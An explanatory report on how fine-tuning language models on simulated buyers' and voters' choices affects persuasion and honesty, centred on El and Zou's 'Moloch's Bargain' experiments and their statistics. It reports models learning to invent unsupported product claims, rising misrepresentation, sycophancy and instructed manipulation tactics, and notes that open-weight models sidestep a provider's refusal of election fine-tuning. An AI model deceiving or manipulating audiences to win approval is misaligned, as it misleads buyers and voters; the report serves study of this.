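# How training language models on buyers' and voters' choices affects their persuasion and honesty

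## Background: persuasion, manipulation and training on approval

Companies and political campaigns use language models, which are programs that produce text, to write advertisements, sales pitches and speeches. They can also use audience-preference training, which trains a model further on how people respond to its messages, such as which pitch they bought from or which statement won their vote. This training can make a model more persuasive, and it can also make it less honest. Anyone judging the result must be able to tell these two changes apart.

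A sales pitch for a Garmin watch case shows how persuasion and manipulation get mixed up. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) gave a language model a product description from an online shop and asked for a one-paragraph sales pitch that stayed true to it. Before training, the model's pitch made no claim about the material. The model was then trained on the choices of customers, who were played by a second language model. After one kind of training, it wrote that the case was made from "high-quality materials". After another kind, it praised the case's soft and flexible silicone, although the description does not mention silicone. El and Zou picked this pitch as an illustration, and it is not typical. Even after training, their check for misrepresentation flagged fewer than 4% of pitches on average.

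### Persuasion, exaggeration, deception and manipulation

Every version of the pitch is persuasion, which means changing what someone believes or chooses through a message, whether honest or not. This includes a pitch that only urges the owner to protect an expensive watch, and there is nothing wrong with that pitch.

The phrase "high-quality materials" looks like exaggeration, because a shopper can't check it and no particular fact would refute it. El and Zou place it in a grey area, since vague praise can inflate a buyer's expectations even if none of it is false.

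"Silicone" is different because it can be checked. Deception means leading someone to a false belief, whether by a false claim, a misleading true claim or an omission. The pitch deceives the buyer if the case is actually hard plastic, but if the case is silicone, the model guessed right and the buyer's belief is true. El and Zou class the sentence as clear misrepresentation either way, because the model made the detail up. That rule is sensible for an evaluator, who can often check a claim only against the source text, meaning the product description or candidate biography that the model must stay true to. But a claim the source text doesn't support may still be true, and the published example shows only that this one was unsupported.

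Manipulation is the wider term. It is influence that works by bypassing or exploiting someone's judgment, and deception is one form of it. The most useful published definition for AI comes from El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*. On their account an output is manipulative if it meets three conditions together:

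- it is likely to convince users to form, strengthen or change a belief, preference or behaviour;
- it does so by exploiting cognitive biases and mental shortcuts, or by misrepresenting information;
- it is likely to damage the autonomy, quality or integrity of the user's decision.

Rational persuasion shares the first condition but works through relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. A campaign message can therefore manipulate without containing a false statement, for instance by stoking a voter's fear until the voter stops weighing anything else. El-Sayed and colleagues acknowledge that the two are hard to separate in practice. Their example is a fitness coach who cites proven health benefits and shames the client's body in the same session. Most real sales talk is probably mixed in this way, so it makes more sense to grade individual claims and tactics than to classify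 whole messages as rational persuasion or manipulation.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from an overlapping team at Google DeepMind, keeps this scheme but tightens the wording. Manipulation now involves *deliberately* getting around a person's capacity to reason, and deception involves deliberately causing false beliefs. The added word is hard to apply to a model trained on sales. It is unclear who deliberated over the silicone claim, since the instructions forbade it and the customers never requested it. Whether a language model deliberates in the relevant sense is disputed, and an evaluator can't settle that from a sales pitch. The 2024 conditions depend on an output's likely effect on its reader, so an evaluator can apply them without resolving that dispute.

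Both papers also separate two kinds of harm. Process harm is damage to a person's deliberation, and it occurs whenever someone is manipulated. Outcome harm depends on what happens as a result. A buyer misled by a made-up claim about the case's material suffers process harm even if the case protects the watch well.

### How a model writes a pitch, and what training changes

A language model writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or word fragment. At each step, it uses the text so far to compute a probability for each option, picks one, and adds it to the text. It computes these probabilities using adjustable numbers called parameters. The two models that El and Zou trained for their main results have about eight billion parameters each. To get a pitch, the user supplies an instruction and the source text, and the model continues from there. For a campaign statement, the source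 text is a candidate's biography, and El and Zou told the model to stay faithful to it while making it as compelling as possible.

The instruction to stay true only makes faithful continuations more likely, and this procedure doesn't check each claim against the source text before the model writes it. Once a model has written that a watch case is soft and flexible, "silicone" is a very likely next word, because so many watch cases are made of it.

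Fine-tuning means taking a model that already writes fluently and training it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. In the simplest version each example pairs a prompt *x* with a target text *y*, and the training procedure adjusts the parameters θ to reduce the loss

L(θ) = −log p_θ(y | x),

where p_θ(y | x) is the probability that the model gives to the target text after that prompt. If the model gives a target word a probability of 1%, the loss on that word is about 4.6. At 50% it is about 0.7. Pushing the loss down therefore makes the model more likely to write text like the targets, including on prompts it has never met. This has become cheap. El and Zou needed one to two hours on a single graphics processor for each of their training runs.

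The effect of training then depends on where *y* comes from. In training on correct answers, a check that doesn't depend on taste determines the target. For example, a program can verify that 17 times 24 is 408 and reject 398, however confidently the model argued for it. In training on approval, the target is whatever the audience preferred. The formula is the same and has no term for truth. Whether the model becomes more or less honest depends on whether the audience's choices happen to favor honesty, and a shopper comparing two pitches doesn't have the source text to check them against.

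Developers already train ordinary chatbots on human approval. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and the developer trains the model towards the ones they rate highly. El-Sayed and colleagues warn that this method can teach a model to project false confidence and adapt itself to the user's preferences. They also cite a 2023 finding by Wei and colleagues that larger models are more prone to agree with users who are wrong, even about arithmetic. Developers can at least ask raters to reward accuracy. A customer buying a watch case is only deciding whether they want it, so training on purchases rewards whatever leads customers to buy, whether or not it is accurate.

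### Who trains on sales and votes, and who bears the cost

Sellers have the clearest motive to train models on people's choices. A shop that compares two pitches side by side already collects the data needed to do this, and at least one vendor says it has trained on such data. *Selling in the Wild* (Tannenbaum, 2026) is the vendor's account of its own product, a sales agent called Javo that it fine-tuned on 4.6 million real commercial conversations. Part of the training used 190,000 pairs of sellers' replies from comparable points in a conversation. The preferred reply in each pair came before the customer stated an intent to buy, made a booking or became a sales lead, and the rejected one came before the customer stalled or left. The company also added examples meant to teach the model to make only claims found in the shop's catalogue, so it evidently sees the risk of unsupported claims.

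Campaigns likewise want votes, but they can't train models on them directly because the ballot is secret. They have to settle for clicks, donations or survey answers. Some suppliers also restrict election training. When El and Zou tried to fine-tune one of OpenAI's models for an election task through the company's paid service, OpenAI's system refused the job. They met no comparable restriction on sales or social media posts. Campaigns could still train models whose parameters anyone can download, as El and Zou did for their election experiments.

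Deception mostly harms people other than the deceiver. Suppose the silicone pitch wins a sale it would otherwise have lost. The seller profits, the buyer gets something other than what they paid for, and a competitor with an accurate pitch loses a customer. Economists call this a market failure, because whoever makes the decision doesn't bear all the harm it causes. El and Zou argue that organisations which deploy persuasive models pay for the harm only when a court or regulator finds them liable.

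Sellers who mislead buyers bear part of the loss themselves, especially if they depend on repeat custom, because buyers return goods, leave angry reviews and shop elsewhere next time. But these losses come later, and a training signal that records only the purchase will miss them. The correction is weaker in elections. A voter who backed a candidate because of an invented record can't take back the vote, and everyone else has to live with the result too.

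Competition adds its own pressure, because a seller who wants to stay honest may lose business to one who is less careful. El and Zou take their title from Scott Alexander's 2014 essay "Meditations on Moloch", in which an ancient god who demands sacrifices stands for competition that drives everyone to give up something they value. They use "Moloch's Bargain" to mean competitive success gained by sacrificing alignment. A model is aligned when it behaves as people intend, which here largely means honestly.

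Their experiments support part of this argument. Training raised the models' win rates and, on most measures, also raised the rate of misrepresentation or other faults. But each model learned from simulated choices between its own drafts, not from competition with rival firms in a market. A race to the bottom is a plausible prediction of what would happen if many firms trained models this way, but the experiments did not show one.

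### How persuasive models are without such training

To find out what audience-preference training adds, an evaluator needs to know how well models persuade without it. *A meta-analysis of the persuasive power of large language models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) is a good starting point because it pools experiments that directly compare a model's messages with human ones. Of the 112 papers its search found, seven met the criteria. These seven covered 17,422 participants and supplied 12 separate estimates.

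Hölbling and colleagues found a pooled difference between models and humans that was close to zero (Hedges' *g* = 0.02, in the models' favour). Hedges' *g* is the gap between two group averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores, with a correction for small samples. In the preprint of the same analysis, they give a 95% confidence interval from −0.048 to 0.093, so the data are consistent with a slight advantage for either humans or models.

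The average result, that models persuade about as well as people, predicts little about any one setting, because roughly three quarters of the variation between the estimates reflected real differences between studies rather than chance. When the analysis considered the language model, the format and the topic together, back-and-forth conversation came out well ahead of single messages. But that analysis had only 12 data points for the three features, and Hölbling and colleagues warn that it may be overfitted. The search ended in May 2025, and the models ranged from GPT-3 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The topics were mostly politics and health, and none of the seven studies tested a sales pitch.

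Newer models are more persuasive than the average in the meta-analysis, at least in political conversation. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, compared chatbots with real campaign advertisements. On whether illegal immigrants should be eligible for in-state college tuition, a chat raised support by 20.3 percentage points over a placebo, against 13.5 points for a video advertisement. An earlier experiment by the same group, one of the seven in the meta-analysis, found no significant difference. In the newer study, a typical chat contained about 600 words from the model, while the video lasted a minute at most. The result therefore shows what a campaign could gain by replacing video advertisements with chats, but gives little evidence about which made the better arguments.

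*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared language models with debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of major international competitions. The researchers gave the debaters paid preparation time and cash bonuses, and measured how far people's agreement with a policy moved on a 100-point scale. The models beat the debaters by 4.6 points. After about eight hours of coaching, which included practice against the AI that had beaten them, the debaters still trailed by 4.1 points. When the researchers limited the model to human typing speed and to messages of about 50 words, instead of its usual length of nearly 300, the gap disappeared (0.0 points, with an interval from −1.7 to 1.6).

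That last result may matter most for judging a sales model. A pitch on a product page is one short paragraph, and the shopper never sees how fast the model produced it. Models' advantage in long conversations seems to come largely from how much information they can deliver, and a single paragraph leaves little room for that. So there is no good reason to assume that an untrained model writes better product copy than a competent human. The right baseline is the untrained model, tested on the same products with the same length limit.

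### Which techniques models use unprompted

A model can write persuasively without being given a sales target. In *Spontaneous Persuasion*, Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026) simulated 6,000 conversations with five models, starting from Reddit questions about marketing, politics, mental health and things people wanted explained. In one condition, the models had no instruction to persuade. Another model then labeled each reply against a list of 40 persuasion techniques.

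Of 7,657 language model replies to Reddit posts, 7,654 contained at least one persuasion technique. Appeals to logic appeared in 68.9% of the replies, and framing (presenting facts so that they favour one reading) appeared in 34.3%. Among 372 human comments on the same posts, 63.4% contained a technique. The human writers appealed to logic much less often (22.6%) and relied more on negative emotion and personal testimony.

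The near-100% figure is mostly not a cause for alarm, because the list is broad enough that giving a reason for a piece of advice counts as a technique, and a longer reply has more chances to contain one. The users were also simulated, and Poungpeth and colleagues note that finding a technique in a message doesn't show that the message persuades anyone. The audit does show that evaluators can't learn how training affected a model just by finding persuasive techniques in its output, because the untrained model would almost certainly have used them too. Changes in the mix of techniques are more informative. When Poungpeth and colleagues told the models to be persuasive, framing rose by 18.4 percentage points, while replies that invited the user to reflect fell by 17.6 points, to 3.7%.

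Outright manipulative tactics are rarer, and how often a model uses them depends heavily on its instructions. Akbulut and colleagues had Google's Gemini 3 Pro discuss public policy with real participants, with the hidden goal of moving them to one side. They looked for eight tactics, including appeals to fear or guilt and false urgency. The model used such tactics in 30.3% of its replies when explicitly told to, and in 8.8% when given only the hidden goal and told not to deceive or invent misinformation.

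On policy questions, the extra manipulation did not make the model significantly more persuasive. Both versions changed people's views more than a set of static information cards did. In a parallel experiment on investment choices, the version instructed to manipulate strengthened people's existing beliefs more often than the other version did. The number of manipulative tactics is therefore a poor measure of persuasion, and a model may start to manipulate without becoming more persuasive.

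## Setting up the contest and the audience

Training a model on an audience's choices requires texts to write about, competing messages about each text, and an audience to choose between the messages. El and Zou published the instructions they gave the writing model and the audience, so an evaluator can check how each part of their design shaped the result.

### How one round works

For the sales contest, El and Zou took product descriptions from the electronics category of a public collection of Amazon data. They used 1,024 descriptions for training and another 1,024 for testing, so the trained model was tested on products that were not in its training set. For elections, they took the same numbers of biographies from CampaignView, a database about candidates for the US Congress. In a third part of the study, models wrote social media posts about news articles.

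In each training round, the model writes two messages about the same source text, with instructions to stay true to it. It writes out its reasoning first, but the audience reads only the finished pitch or campaign statement.

Twenty simulated audience members then read both messages. OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini, a small language model, plays all twenty. For each, it receives a description of the character and instructions to respond as that character would, writes the character's thoughts about the two messages, and votes for one. The message with more votes becomes a training example. Twenty voters can split ten to ten, which adding one more voter would prevent.

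After training, the new model competes against the original on the test texts. El and Zou report the excess win rate, which is a model's share of wins minus 50%. A model that wins 56% of its contests has an excess win rate of 6 percentage points.

Some source texts contain very little information about the product. One of El and Zou's examples is a refurbished Samsung watch whose title mentions GPS and a heart-rate sensor, but whose description is entirely about Amazon's programme for refurbished goods. A model writing about that watch can easily invent plausible features to fill a paragraph. An evaluator should therefore note how much usable information each source text contains, because results from thin descriptions may not hold for products with full specifications.

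The instructions to the audience also matter. El and Zou told the simulated customers that they had come across two products and would buy one, although both pitches described the same product. If only one pitch mentions silicone, the customer sees what looks like a real difference between two watch cases. The simulated voters read that two candidates were running, although both statements came from one person's biography. Because the candidates shared a biography, they couldn't differ in party or record, which decide many votes in a real election.

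The simulated audience never sees the source text and never uses the product. Real shoppers also decide before using the product, but they can usually look at photographs, specifications and reviews. El and Zou acknowledge that real users could draw on outside knowledge and penalise made-up claims, which might reduce the harm from training. One easy check is to show the same pairs to a second simulated audience that has the source text, and count how many choices change.

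### Biographies or demographic profiles

A simulated audience member needs a persona, a description of the person the model is to play. El and Zou took their twenty personas from *PRODIGy* (Occhipinti, Tekiroğlu and Guerini, 2023), a collection built from film scripts for dialogue research, with biographies from fan sites and Wikipedia. Their two printed examples are Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*, who lives in Kansas and loves her dog Toto, and Alexander, a bitter Shakespearean actor from the comedy *Galaxy Quest*.

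Biographies give the model a character to reason from, so the twenty members have some basis for disagreeing. But Dorothy's biography contains nothing about what she would want from a watch case or how she votes, so gpt-4o-mini has to make up those preferences. There is also no reason to think that a sample of film characters resembles the people who buy electronics.

El and Zou repeated their experiments with demographic profiles, which gave each audience member an age from 16 to 70, a sex, an education level, an income level, and a home in the city or the country. The main advantage of such profiles is that an evaluator can match them to a real customer base or electorate. El and Zou instead drew each attribute at random with equal probabilities, so a 16-year-old with a high income was as likely as a 45-year-old with one, and some of the voters were under voting age. The profiles also left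 out party, which a real election poll would normally include.

The choice of persona changed the measured gains considerably. Text feedback, a training method that also uses the audience's written reasons, gave the Qwen model an excess win rate in sales of 0.5 points when the customers were film characters and 7.8 points when they were demographic profiles. An evaluator who tried only the film characters would have concluded that Qwen learned almost nothing about selling. Several of the honesty results also changed with the audience.

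In *Data-Driven Persona-Conditioned Agents for A/B Test Simulation*, Benomar, Perelli and colleagues at Amazon (2026) compared different kinds of persona against the outcomes of 40 past A/B tests, in which a company shows two versions of something to random groups of customers and compares the results. Half the tests measured clicks and half measured subscriptions. The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play shoppers and score both versions, then counted how often the simulation picked the version that had done better with real customers.

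| What the persona contained | Correct on clicks | Correct on subscriptions |
|---|---|---|
| No persona | 45% | 65% |
| One generic shopper | 40% | 60% |
| Demographic attributes only | 65% | 30% |
| Film ratings | 65% | 60% |
| Survey answers | 60% | 75% |
| Public purchase records | 70% | 90% |
| The shop's own behavioural records | 75% | 80% |

Each figure comes from 20 tests and has a standard error of about 10 points, so the small gaps in the table could be due to chance. The fall to 30% for demographic attributes is large enough to take seriously. Personas built from shopping behaviour did best on both measures. One set of these used public data, so a regulator without access to a shop's records could build something similar. The film-rating personas came from real people's reviews, so they are better grounded than El and Zou's film characters, but on subscriptions they did no better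 than using no persona.

However, more personal detail does not make a simulated person accurate. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) tested *digital twins*, which are models given rich information about one real individual, by comparing their answers with that person's. The average correlation was 0.20, and the twins were only modestly more accurate than the model without the personal information. Good personas may help an evaluator predict which version a crowd prefers, but they give little basis for claims about what a particular customer would do.

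### A forced choice or an option to decline

In El and Zou's experiments, customers had to buy one of the two products and voters had to support one of the two candidates. A forced choice gets a usable answer from every reader, and simulated readers seem to be better at comparing messages than at judging one alone. When Benomar and colleagues showed each version separately, the simulation picked the real winner in only 40% to 45% of tests.

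Accuracy also depends on how readers compare the two messages. When they picked one of the two versions, the format closest to El and Zou's, they were right on 80% of subscription tests but only 45% of click tests. Asking them to score each version from 1 to 10 raised the click figure to 75%. That advantage did not hold for two other Claude models, so both formats are worth trying on a few cases with known outcomes.

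A forced choice can't show whether anyone would have bought the product. Readers may dislike both pitches and still have to pick one, and the winner becomes a training example. In their abstract, El and Zou describe an excess win rate of 6.26 points as a 6.3% increase in sales, and one of 4.87 points as a 4.9% gain in vote share. Those descriptions overstate the results, because both pitches were for the same product and a customer who switches from one to the other adds no sale. The simulation also didn't let customers buy nothing or voters abstain.

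Adding "neither" as an answer would fix this in principle, because the evaluator could then report how many readers declined as well as how the rest divided. But simulated customers are probably too willing to act. Hut and Masoero (2026), in *Can AI Agents Simulate A/B Test Outcomes?*, found that before correction, their simulated shoppers were more active than the real customers they represented. An option to decline is therefore most informative with real people. With a simulated audience, the forced choice is defensible as long as nobody reads the result as a sales forecast.

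### The test on people

El and Zou checked one result with human participants. They recruited 40 people through Prolific, a paid survey platform, and divided them into two groups. One group judged pitches for 25 products and the other for 24 others. For each product, participants saw two pitches in random order, one from the original Llama model and one from the same model after training with text feedback, and chose the one that would make them more likely to buy the product.

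One person in each group failed an attention check, leaving 38 valid respondents. They skipped a few questions and made 925 choices. The trained model's pitch won 520 of these, or 56.2%. Its excess win rate was 6.2 points among people, compared with 5.9 in simulation.

El and Zou call this strong evidence that gains in simulation carry over to real people. It is encouraging, but the close match is partly luck, because the human result has a margin of error of at least about 3 points either way. The human test also covered only a model that had improved clearly in simulation. Testing Qwen, which had gained almost nothing with the film-character audience, would have shown whether people also saw little or no improvement.

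The margin of error is wider than 3 points because the 925 choices were not independent, although El and Zou treated them as if they were. About 19 people judged each pair of pitches, and if one pitch was plainly better, most of them would have chosen it for the same reason. Each person also judged 24 or 25 pairs, and someone who likes enthusiastic copy would have favoured it repeatedly.

Survey statisticians measure this loss of information with the design effect,

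D = 1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where *m* is the number of answers about each pair and ρ is how alike those answers are, from 0 for no more alike than chance to 1 for complete agreement. Dividing 925 by D gives the number of independent answers that would carry the same information. El and Zou do not report ρ, but it is easy to see how much depends on it. With *m* at about 19:

- if ρ is 0, the 95% interval for the trained model's share runs from 53.0% to 59.4%;
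- if ρ is 0.1, the 925 choices are worth about 332, and the interval runs from 50.9% to 61.6%;
- if ρ is 0.2, they are worth about 202, and the interval runs from 49.4% to 63.1%, which includes an even split.

The result stops being statistically significant at the 5% level when ρ reaches about 0.15. ρ would be that high if the trained pitch's underlying vote share typically differed from its average by about 19 points, with around 75% of the votes for some products and 37% for others. Variation of that size seems quite possible when some pitches contain a striking claim and others hardly differ. The calculation also doesn't account for the similarity between one person's answers.

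A similar problem changed the conclusion of *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026), which reanalysed data on language models choosing between human-written and model-written texts. When Żatuchin counted every choice separately, the models appeared to favour their own text (z = 3.9, compared with 3.78 in El and Zou's human test). But the results for different pairings of writer and chooser varied about four times as much as that method assumes. When Żatuchin treated each pairing as one observation, the apparent favouritism was no longer distinguishable from chance (p = 0.14).

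El and Zou's trained model probably improved, and 56.2% is still the best estimate of its share. A better analysis would account for variation among both products and people. A better test would use several hundred products with fewer judgments of each, which would help much more than adding people to the same 49 pairs.

El and Zou did not run this test on campaign statements or social media posts. Their evidence that training helps models win over voters comes entirely from gpt-4o-mini.

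### How well simulated audiences predict real choices

Simulation is attractive mainly because it costs less than recruiting people. One pass over the 1,024 training products with twenty customers takes 20,480 judgments. If each person judged 25 pairs, as in the human test, the developer would need more than 800 people, and would need them again for every new version of the model. Simulation also avoids showing misleading messages to the public. El and Zou point out that some buyers may soon rely on AI assistants to choose products for them, in which case a simulated customer would be close to the real one.

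Some evidence supports the accuracy of simulated audiences. In a 2026 *Nature* study, Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues had GPT-4 simulate people's responses in 70 preregistered survey experiments in the United States. In their earlier manuscript, which El and Zou cite in support of simulation, the correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.85. It stayed high for studies that were not yet public when the model's training data ended, so memory of published results can't fully explain it. But the predicted effects were systematically too large.

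Simulated consumers can also reproduce the results of product surveys. *LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings* (Maier, Rismal and colleagues, 2025) used 57 surveys about personal care products, with 9,300 human responses. Asking a model directly for a number produced unrealistic answers, so the researchers let it answer in words and converted its answers into ratings. This method reached 90% of the reliability that people show when they take the same survey twice. Two of the researchers worked for Colgate-Palmolive, which sells such products.

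Those surveys measured how much people wanted different products. El and Zou's audience had the harder task of detecting the effect of changing a few sentences about one product. A simulation can do well on the first task and badly on the second. *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (2026) argues that, across social science, answers that look like people's do not show that a model can predict how people respond to a change.

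A/B tests come closer to what a seller needs to know, but simulated shoppers have a weaker record of predicting them. Hut and Masoero, who also work at Amazon, simulated 67 past marketing tests and paired each simulated shopper with a real customer who had taken part. The simulation got the direction of the effect right 70% of the time. Always predicting an improvement would have been right 57% of the time, and repeating the same real test would have shown the same direction only 69% of the time, because the effects were so small. Hut and Masoero conclude that their result is not clear evidence of any predictive signal.

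Benomar and colleagues report higher accuracy, 75% to 80%, but they excluded tests without a clear outcome. They also found on public rating data that accuracy rises with the size of the difference between the options. Two pitches for the same watch case, from two versions of the same model, will often differ only slightly, and simulated shoppers are least reliable on such close comparisons.

The one direct test of gpt-4o-mini on real clicks is in *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (2026), which asked the model to estimate how often a typical reader would click on headlines from the website Upworthy. Phrasing a headline as a question lowered real readers' click rate by 0.116 percentage points. The model predicted a fall of 0.045 points, less than half the actual size. Hut and Masoero's simulated shoppers, by contrast, reacted several times too strongly. So an evaluator can't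 correct simulated results by a standard factor, and has to compare each simulated audience with real outcomes first.

Simulated readers may also have different tastes from people. *AI-AI Bias* (Laurito and colleagues, 2024) compared human-written and model-written descriptions of the same products, and its human raters mostly preferred the human-written ones. Żatuchin reports that in the later, published version of the data, people chose GPT-4's descriptions 36% of the time, while the five language models tested chose them 77% to 95% of the time. The human raters were research assistants rather than shoppers, but that is unlikely to explain a gap of at least 41 percentage points.

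In El and Zou's contest a model wrote both messages, so this preference did not automatically favour either one. It could still affect the training, because a model that learns to appeal to gpt-4o-mini may move towards prose that language models like and people don't. El and Zou raise the narrower concern that the audience may favour text in its own style. Żatuchin's reanalysis detected no such preference (estimate 1.9 points, interval −0.8 to 4.6).

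The order of the messages is a simpler problem, but it can have a large effect. In half the runs for which Żatuchin had the data, the model chose by position, regardless of content, on at least 40% of the items. One model chose the first text 92% of the time. Anyone using a simulated audience should show every pair in both orders and count how often the choice follows the position.

Training the simulator on real behaviour can help. Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, trained models on 2.9 million responses from 210 experiments. On studies outside its training data, the best model's predictions were 36% closer to the distribution of people's answers than before that training. Hut and Masoero used a less demanding method, adjusting their simulated shoppers to match customers' behaviour before each test began.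 Across 16 tests, this cut the squared error in predicted effect sizes by a factor of about 77. The adjustment corrected for the simulated shoppers' overreaction, but a seller choosing between two pitches also needs the simulator to predict correctly which one will do better.

The evidence is less favourable for elections. In *Multi-dimensional Bias in Modeling Multi-dimensional Preferences*, Hung, Midha and colleagues (2026) had five models, including gpt-4o-mini, repeat six published political experiments in which people chose between profiles, such as those of two candidates, with randomly varied features. They gave each simulated respondent a real participant's demographic details and the same profiles that participant saw. The models sometimes correctly predicted whether a feature helped or hurt, but they did poorly on effect sizes, individual choices and differences between groups.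 The published results may have been in the models' training data, and Hung and colleagues treat even this performance as an upper bound.

Smith (2026), in *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, a study for the Pew Research Center, found that simulated respondents estimated public opinion poorly, with especially large errors for Republicans and Black adults. The companion report, *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026), adds that they exaggerated the differences between demographic groups and made some answers look nearly universal. If El and Zou's simulated voters did the same, a slight preference among real voters could have become a lopsided vote in the simulation. A campaign could also train its model to appeal to an exaggerated version of the groups it wants to reach. To check, an evaluator would have to show real voters from each party statements written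 by the model before and after training, and report the results for each group separately.

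## Training on what the audience chooses

After an audience chooses between two messages, the developer must use that choice to update the model's parameters. El and Zou tried two methods, rejection fine-tuning and text feedback, both of which train the model to imitate winning messages. Advertising platforms have also used reinforcement learning, in which a second model learns to predict the audience's response and the writing model is trained to produce messages that score well on those predictions.

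### Rejection fine-tuning

Rejection fine-tuning (RFT) uses the ordinary fine-tuning loss, with the audience choosing the target text. For a source text *a*, the model writes *n* messages, m₁ to mₙ, and *y* is the number of the one that most of the audience prefers. The loss is

L_RFT(θ) = −E[log π_θ(m_y | a)],

where π_θ(m_y | a) is the probability that the model, with parameters θ, gives to the winning message after reading the source text. E stands for the average over all source texts. El and Zou set *n* to 2.

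The example below applies the real steps to the refurbished Samsung watch from their product set, using invented drafts and votes.

1. The model reads the watch's title and description, with the instruction to write a pitch that stays true to them. It writes some reasoning and then a pitch, and does this twice.
2. Draft A stresses that suppliers have inspected the watch and that an unhappy buyer can get a refund. Draft B stresses the heart-rate sensor and adds that the battery lasts for days.
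3. Twenty simulated customers read both pitches. Seven choose A and thirteen choose B.
4. The developer discards draft A. Draft B becomes the target text, together with the reasoning that led to it, and the instruction and product details become the prompt.
5. Training adjusts the parameters so that the model gives draft B a higher probability after that prompt.

Neither the title nor the description mentions battery life. Training makes all of draft B more likely, including the battery claim, even if all thirteen customers chose the draft for the heart-rate sensor. The loss is also the same whether a draft wins 13–7 or 20–0, and it doesn't use the losing draft.

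El and Zou made a single pass over 1,024 products in batches of 16, so an RFT run updated the parameters only 64 times. They used LoRA, which leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small set of added ones. This is why one run took one to two GPU-hours.

A little arithmetic shows how far one such round can move a model. Suppose the model mentions battery life in a fraction *p* of its drafts, and a draft that mentions it beats one that doesn't with probability *q*. Among the winning drafts, the fraction that mentions battery life is

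p′ = p² + 2p(1 − p)q.

If *p* is 10% and *q* is 60%, the fraction rises to 11.8%. If battery claims won every time, it would rise to 19%. So if the trained model uses each selling point as often as its training examples do, one round with two drafts can't quite double how often it uses any of them.

The same reasoning gives a figure to compare win rates with. If all customers ranked pitches the same way, the better of two drafts would beat a fresh draft from the original model two times in three, because each of the three drafts is equally likely to be the best. A model that imitated the winners perfectly would then have an excess win rate of about 17 percentage points above 50%. A developer could increase this by repeating the round with drafts written by the trained model.

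### Text feedback

RFT can't tell the model which part of a pitch won. Text feedback (TFB) tries to supply that information from the comments that the simulated customers write before they vote. It adds a second task, in which the model sees both pitches and learns to predict what the customers thought of them:

L_TFB(θ) = L_RFT(θ) − λ E[ Σᵢ log π_θ(tᵢ | a, m₁, …, mₙ) ].

Here tᵢ is customer *i*'s comment, the sum runs over all *k* customers, and λ is the weight of the second task. El and Zou used 20 customers and set λ to 1. Each product therefore contributes one term for the winning pitch and 20 for the comments, so most of the terms in the loss don't train the model to write pitches.

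In the watch example, one customer might comment that several days of battery life would suit a camping trip, and another that the refund in draft A is reassuring. The model learns to predict both comments, so TFB also makes some use of the losing draft. The method relies on transfer. Because the same parameters write the pitches and predict the comments, learning what customers remark on may change what the model writes.

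The prompt for this second task instructs the model to consider its character but has no field for the customer's biography. The model therefore learns what this audience generally thinks, but not how Dorothy's tastes differ from Alexander's.

### The gains in simulated sales and elections

El and Zou trained Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and Alibaba's Qwen3-8B with both methods. For sales, they also trained gpt-4o-mini, the model that played the customers. The figures are excess win rates, in percentage points, against the same model before training.

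| Model and audience | Sales, RFT | Sales, TFB | Elections, RFT | Elections, TFB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, film characters | +6.26 | +5.93 | +4.16 | +4.87 |
| Qwen, film characters | +0.08 | +0.52 | +2.41 | +3.04 |
| Llama, demographic profiles | +8.82 | +7.09 | +5.50 | +7.10 |
| Qwen, demographic profiles | +3.99 | +7.75 | +3.99 | +4.90 |
| gpt-4o-mini, film characters | +8.08 | +6.38 | no run | no run |
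| gpt-4o-mini, demographic profiles | +4.85 | +5.24 | no run | no run |

Two copies of the same model would split the choices evenly, so an excess win rate of 6 points means that the trained model wins about 56 choices in every 100 instead of 50. The figures are probably shares of individual votes rather than of whole contests, because a result of +0.08 would be hard to get from 1,024 contests that are each won, lost or tied. Half a win would move the rate by 0.05 points and a whole win by 0.10. If the figures are shares of votes, Llama's +6.26 means that on average a little over 11 of the 20 customers chose the trained model's pitch, instead of 10. That is a modest shift, about a third of the 17-point yardstick.

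El and Zou give no margins of error for these win rates. Counting each product once gives a margin of about 3 points either way. Llama's gains are larger than that for both audiences. With the film characters as the audience, Qwen's election gains are about as large as the margin, and its sales gains can't be distinguished from zero.

El and Zou conclude that TFB gives stronger and more consistent gains than RFT. The election results fit this, since TFB did better in all four comparisons. In sales, each method did better in three of the six comparisons, and with the film characters the averages for Llama and Qwen were almost identical (3.17 points for RFT and 3.23 for TFB). El and Zou also seem to have trained each combination only once, because the 24 combinations in their main experiments took only about 75 GPU-hours in total, including the time spent writing and comparing messages. A second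 run could easily reverse a difference of half a point. For an evaluator, the choice of audience matters more than the choice between the two methods.

### Reward models and reinforcement learning

In both of these methods, the audience has to read every pair of drafts. The developer can avoid this by training a reward model on past choices to predict how well a message will do. The model can then score as many new messages as the developer wants.

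A reward model gives each message *y*, written for a prompt *x*, a score r(x, y). The usual way to train it assumes that the gap between two scores determines how often one message beats the other:

P(y₁ beats y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

This is the Bradley–Terry model. Equal scores give each message a 50% chance of being chosen, and a one-point lead gives the higher-scoring message a 73% chance. Training adjusts the reward model to reduce −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), where y_w is the message that won and y_l is the one that lost.

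Reinforcement learning then trains the writing model on these scores. The model writes a message, the reward model scores it, and the training algorithm makes that message more likely if it scored better than expected and less likely if it scored worse. This uses more of the available information than RFT, which trains only on the winning messages. The model also keeps writing new messages as it changes, and can end up far from where it began.

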